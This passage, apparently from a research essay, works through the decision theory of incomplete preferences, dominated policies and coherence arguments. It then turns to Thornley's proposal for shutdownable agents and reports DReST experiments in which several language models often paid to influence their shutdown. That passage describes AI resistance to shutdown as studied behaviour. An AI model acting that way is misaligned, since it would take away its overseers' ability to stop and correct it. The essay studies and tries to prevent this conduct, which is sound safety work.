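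If the fruit agent puts weight w on apples and 1−w on oranges, the heads trade, (4,-2), is worth 4w − 2(1−w) = 6w − 2, and the tails trade, (-2,4), is worth 4 − 6w. Refusing is worth 0 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

| Policy | Best when the weight on apples is |
|---|---|
| Accept only on tails | at most 1/3 |
| Accept both | from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Accept only on heads | at least 2/3 |
| Refuse both | never |

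Refusing on heads requires a weight w of at most one third, and refusing on tails requires at least two thirds, so no completion of the agent's preferences permits refusing both offers. The same calculation applies to an agent that tosses its own coin, which can be willing to randomise on tails only if w is exactly two thirds, and at that weight it accepts on heads. No weight makes the agent indifferent in both worlds, which is why randomising over both offers loses fruit.

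The trader's odds don't appear in the calculation. As long as heads and tails are both possible, some policy dominates refusing both, though it may have to be random. With the coin that lands heads three times in four, only random policies dominate refusing, so the theorem would be false without them.

Accepting every trade the agent can't rank against keeping what it has is no safer than refusing them all. Suppose the trader offers one apple for three oranges on heads, (1,-3), and one orange for three apples on tails, (-3,1). The agent can't rank either trade against (0,0). Accepting on heads makes sense only if apples get at least three quarters of the weight, and accepting on tails only if they get at most one quarter. An agent that accepts both loses one apple and one orange on average.

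These results depend on which utility functions the agent has. Refusing both of the original trades is undominated if the agent has a third utility function, which is 1 if it keeps at least its present amount of both fruits and 0 otherwise. Refusing is best if apples and oranges have equal weights and the third function has at least twice the weight of either. The agent that refuses then acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who cares about fruit and also strongly dislikes losing any.

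### What the weights leave open

The theorem comes close to what the coherence argument needs. Within a single problem, an agent that avoids ex ante dominated policies will do what some expected-utility maximiser would do. But the weights describe the policy the agent picks, and the agent doesn't need to have them beforehand.

The fruit agent has no preference between accepting both trades, which averages (1,1), and accepting only on heads, which averages (2,-1). It still has no preference if accepting both yields an extra tenth of each fruit. A maximiser willing to choose either of the original policies would need a weight of exactly two thirds on apples, so it would prefer accepting both once the extra fruit was added. Therefore, although some weight fits whichever policy the agent follows, no single weight fits everything it is willing to do.

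Different problems may also require different weights. Suppose the agent accepts only on heads this year, and next year the trader unexpectedly offers the same game again. The agent may then accept only on tails. It would average (1,1) over the two games, whereas always accepting would have averaged (2,2). If it had known about both games at the start, it would have been following a dominated policy. But it didn't know, so it never chose a dominated policy after comparing policies for the two games together.

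The theorem's reach therefore depends on how much of its life an agent plans at once. If the agent can assign a probability to every offer it will ever receive, and cares about its final stock of fruit, one set of weights covers its whole life, much as one exchange rate had to cover the trader's two promised days. The theorem constrains an agent much less if it handles its problems one at a time.

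Finally, the theorem concerns the ex ante test. Lederman can accept the proof and still deny that the refuser has made a mistake, because under Negative Dominance the agent doesn't have to prefer the gamble.

Thornley's definition of "dominated" allows both readings. He calls a strategy dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If expected apples and expected oranges count as respects, refusing both trades is dominated. But refusing both is not dominated if the only respects are features of the bundle the agent ends up with, since the agent would have given up some fruit in each trade. This ambiguity doesn't affect his main complaint that the cited theorems don't establish the premise on either reading.

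### Does acting like a maximiser make an agent one?

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* raised a version of the trammelling worry, suspecting that Thornley's Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences as the agent makes choices. The commenter compared this to a program that puts off each calculation until somebody asks for the answer. Such an agent wouldn't mind completing its preferences at the start, since it expects to do so anyway.

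Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences would become more complete, but thought they would become fully complete only after the agent had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

The commenter's description always seems to fit because, by the weights theorem, every undominated policy in any one problem is also the policy of some maximiser. For the same reason, an observer who watches an agent handle one problem well can't tell whether it has gaps. The observer has to see the agent in several unconnected problems, or know what else it would have been willing to do. Thornley gets this kind of evidence for a gap by applying the small-improvement test to choices that the agent makes outside a money pump.

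Reliable choices also may not always express preferences. Suppose the agent's plan makes it keep B when the trader offers A-. An agent that preferred B to A- would also pay a little to make B more likely and A- less likely. An agent that keeps B only because of its plan may not. Thornley has raised this possibility without claiming to know how artificial agents would behave. It matters a great deal for his purposes because he wants to prevent AI systems from paying to change their chance of being shut down.

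Another critic argued that anybody who can build a capable agent with gaps in its preferences, plus a rule that keeps those gaps from leading to bad choices, could as easily build one with complete preferences and no such rule. That may well be true. If so, we have reason to expect that designers who don't care about gaps won't produce them, but the argument gives no reason to expect that an agent with gaps will lose them.

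### Will an agent fill its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones. On their account, the only preferences that don't create this incentive are those that already amount to a utility function.

Preferences are called strongly incomplete if the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The bundles A = (0,0), B = (1,1) and C = (4,-2) are an example. The small-improvement test uses the same pattern.

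For any such trio, they generalise John and David's pizza contract. A suitably random completion moves some probability from A to B and leaves the chance of C as it was. They then argue that preferences without such trios must be a utility function in disguise:

- Put each option in a group of its own.
- Merge two groups whenever there is no preference between any member of one and any member of the other, and repeat until no more groups can merge.
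- Any two groups that remain contain at least one pair that the system ranks. If it ranked some pairs across the two groups and not others, there would be a strongly incomplete trio, so it must rank them all, and in the same direction.
- Number the groups from worst to best. The numbers are the utilities.

One commenter doubted that these numbers always describe a system well. Suppose John and David both want to live and neither would die for the other. "John lives and David dies" falls into the same group as "David lives and John dies", so the two outcomes get the same utility. This suggests that nobody minds which happens, but John and David each strongly prefer the outcome in which they live.

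The coin game with fruit raises a further difficulty. The agent doesn't rank any of the possible results, (0,0), (4,-2) and (-2,4), above another. They contain no strongly incomplete trio, so Wentworth and Lorell's method puts all three in one group. An agent that refuses both trades then counts as a utility maximiser that finds the three bundles equally good, even though its policy is ex ante dominated. Their ranking of states doesn't reveal this loss because it leaves out how much of each fruit the agent expects. A committee with one member for each fruit would still sign a contract to accept both trades, so the idea of a contract applies even where their method finds no strongly incomplete trio.

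Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they trade. If they also looked ahead when trading, they might accept a pizza they dislike in the hope of exchanging it later, and its value to them would fall as time ran out. The contract would then have to specify a policy, not just a ranking. They also have no incentive to sign if some of the trades have no chance of coming up, since a promise to accept an offer that never comes has no effect.

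### Who has the incentive?

In his replies to the post, Thornley asks which agent would feel this pressure. An agent that foresees a sequence of offers can plan for it, and so already gets the improvement that a contract would bring. An agent that doesn't foresee the offers never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares it to a person who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

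The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that a designer might fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences, and that ordinary neural network training might do so unintentionally. But the coherence argument was supposed to show that advanced agents would become maximisers because they would recognise this as the only way to avoid dominated strategies. That is different from a claim about what designers may do, and designers who think gaps are useful can try to keep them.

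When a coin toss decides which offer the fruit agent gets, the agent has a reason to commit beforehand to how it will answer each of the two offers. It can do this without deciding what an orange is worth in general, so the incentive to commit is much weaker than an incentive to complete its preferences.

Another commenter pointed out that Thornley's defence seems to cover cyclic preferences too. A short-sighted agent with such preferences could keep paying to trade round the cycle forever without minding, since every trade satisfies the preference it has at the time. People expect advanced agents to avoid such cycles because something, such as a training process, weeds out agents that keep losing. If so, the question is whether the same process would weed out agents with preferential gaps.

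The answer depends on which situations the agents face. In the earlier case, an agent faced one of two equally likely pumps and couldn't tell which, so it had an even chance of missing an improvement whatever it did. An example with fruit shows what that means for a designer. Let A be (0,0), A+ (1,1), B (4,-2) and B+ (5,-1). In one pump, the trader offers A+ only if the agent has taken B. In the other, the trader offers B+ only if the agent has kept A. Assume that the agent accepts A+ or B+ when the trader offers it.

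| Agent's habit | Pumps equally likely | Pump with A+ comes up 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep A | (2.5,-0.5) | (2,-0.4) |
| Always take B | (2.5,-0.5) | (2.2,-0.2) |
| Toss a coin | (2.5,-0.5) | (2.1,-0.3) |

With equal chances, the designer gains nothing by giving the agent a preference between A and B. At 60 per cent, always taking B yields, on average, a fifth more of each fruit than always keeping A. So a training process may favour filling a gap in the agent's preferences, but only if one kind of problem is more likely than the other and the agent can't tell them apart.

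Thornley also notes that the designer could have good reasons to commit even an agent with complete preferences to certain choices. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a short-sighted agent would do well to accept a mushroom pizza, even if it dislikes mushrooms, because it could then trade for sausage. He therefore suspects that the argument is mostly about how useful commitments are for agents that can't look ahead, whether or not their preferences are complete.

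An agent that prefers x to y normally has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer y, it would make choices that look bad to it now. Thornley concedes that this reason doesn't apply to preferential gaps. If an agent has no preference between x and y and later comes to prefer x, it will choose x, which it had no objection to before. When a commenter raised the point, he answered that such indifference "remains an issue". He has considered training agents to want to keep their present pattern of preferences, but says he wouldn't want to rely on it.

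By the same reasoning, an agent that already follows an undominated policy has no strong reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Minor practical considerations could then decide whether it does. If changing its preferences takes effort, the agent will leave them alone, and if a fixed exchange rate saves it a lot of planning, it may adopt one.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley is interested in incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem. Two theorems suggest that a capable agent will rarely lack a preference about when people shut it down. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that both theorems assume complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one, the slightest improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may resist shutdown to get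 it. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two, it will still lack a preference after a small improvement to one of them.

He therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent. The agent may prefer one short life to another, or one long life to another, but it lacks a preference between any short life and any long one, however much either is improved.

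Suppose the training has gone wrong in other ways and the agent wants only paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend a paperclip on making early shutdown less likely:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley wants an agent that compares the options separately for each length of life. Such an agent allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both columns. Under the condition he calls Neutrality, the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths. He derives Neutrality from POST and some further assumptions, chiefly that an agent with no preference among several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely.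 For example, if you have no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel at an ice cream shop, you won't bribe the owner to bias the spin. The conclusion about shutdown also requires that the agent always loses something by resisting.

Unlike the fruit agent's preferences, a neutral agent's preferences over lotteries cannot be represented by any set of utility functions. Neutrality requires the agent to prefer "Allow" to "Resist" however small the chances of late shutdown under "Allow" and early shutdown under "Resist". If a set of utility functions represented this preference, "Allow" would always have at least as high an expected value as "Resist" under each function. In the limit, as those chances approach zero, each function would have to rate a short life with one paperclip at least as highly as a long life with two. The agent would then weakly prefer the short life, but POST requires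 a preferential gap between the two lives.

The weights theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a neutral agent to settle on an exchange rate between short and long lives. Thornley says the agent's preferences will be complete once people deploy it. A competent agent never regards any length of life as impossible, so all its real choices will be between lotteries that include every length. His fuller principle, Neutrality+, ranks these lotteries by expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He relies on resolute choice to deal with money pumps. Even if resolute choice is irrational, as Gustafsson argues, an engineer needs to know only whether an agent can choose that way.

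Experiments have begun to test whether training can produce such agents. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reward scheme called DReST. The agent plays the same game many times and gets less reward for repeating a length of life it has already chosen. It can't remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then perform as well as possible within it. In their 2025 paper, Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents collecting coins on a grid learned to do both.

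In April 2026, Cullen, Garland and colleagues reported in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the method also worked with larger networks and with a language model. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results, and reran those experiments. The corrected version, dated 7 October 2026, covers four language models.

In the most relevant test, each model faces a trade-off like the paperclip agent's. In one example, the model must summarise a legal case and has a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown. It can cut that chance to 25 per cent by spending time on a script. Doing so lowers its score by two points out of ten at either shutdown time but raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. The team compared DReST with ordinary training that rewarded only the score, and also ran a version in which the expected gain was always small.

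| Share of answers that pay to influence shutdown | Ordinary training | DReST | Ordinary training, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The models had trained only on choices without chance events, so the drop is some evidence for Thornley's claim that POST leads to Neutrality, though the rate is still far above the zero that Neutrality requires. The drop doesn't seem to be due to general randomness. Two of the models fell below 50 per cent when the gain was small, which noise alone wouldn't cause, and all four still influenced shutdown at least 94 per cent of the time when doing so raised their score at one or both shutdown times and lowered it at neither.

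Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that using such agents leads to losses. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and brings extra coins within reach. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a DReST agent does so only half the time, however many coins the longer game contains. The team's measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss because it scores the agent only against what was possible in a game of the length it chose. The team acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who defends evading taxes by arguing that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail.

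Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for ten dollars to protect your car. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you would rather have kept the ten dollars. You should still pay, because you prefer an intact windscreen and paying makes one more likely. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a short life and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, though the people who wanted the extra coins still go without them.
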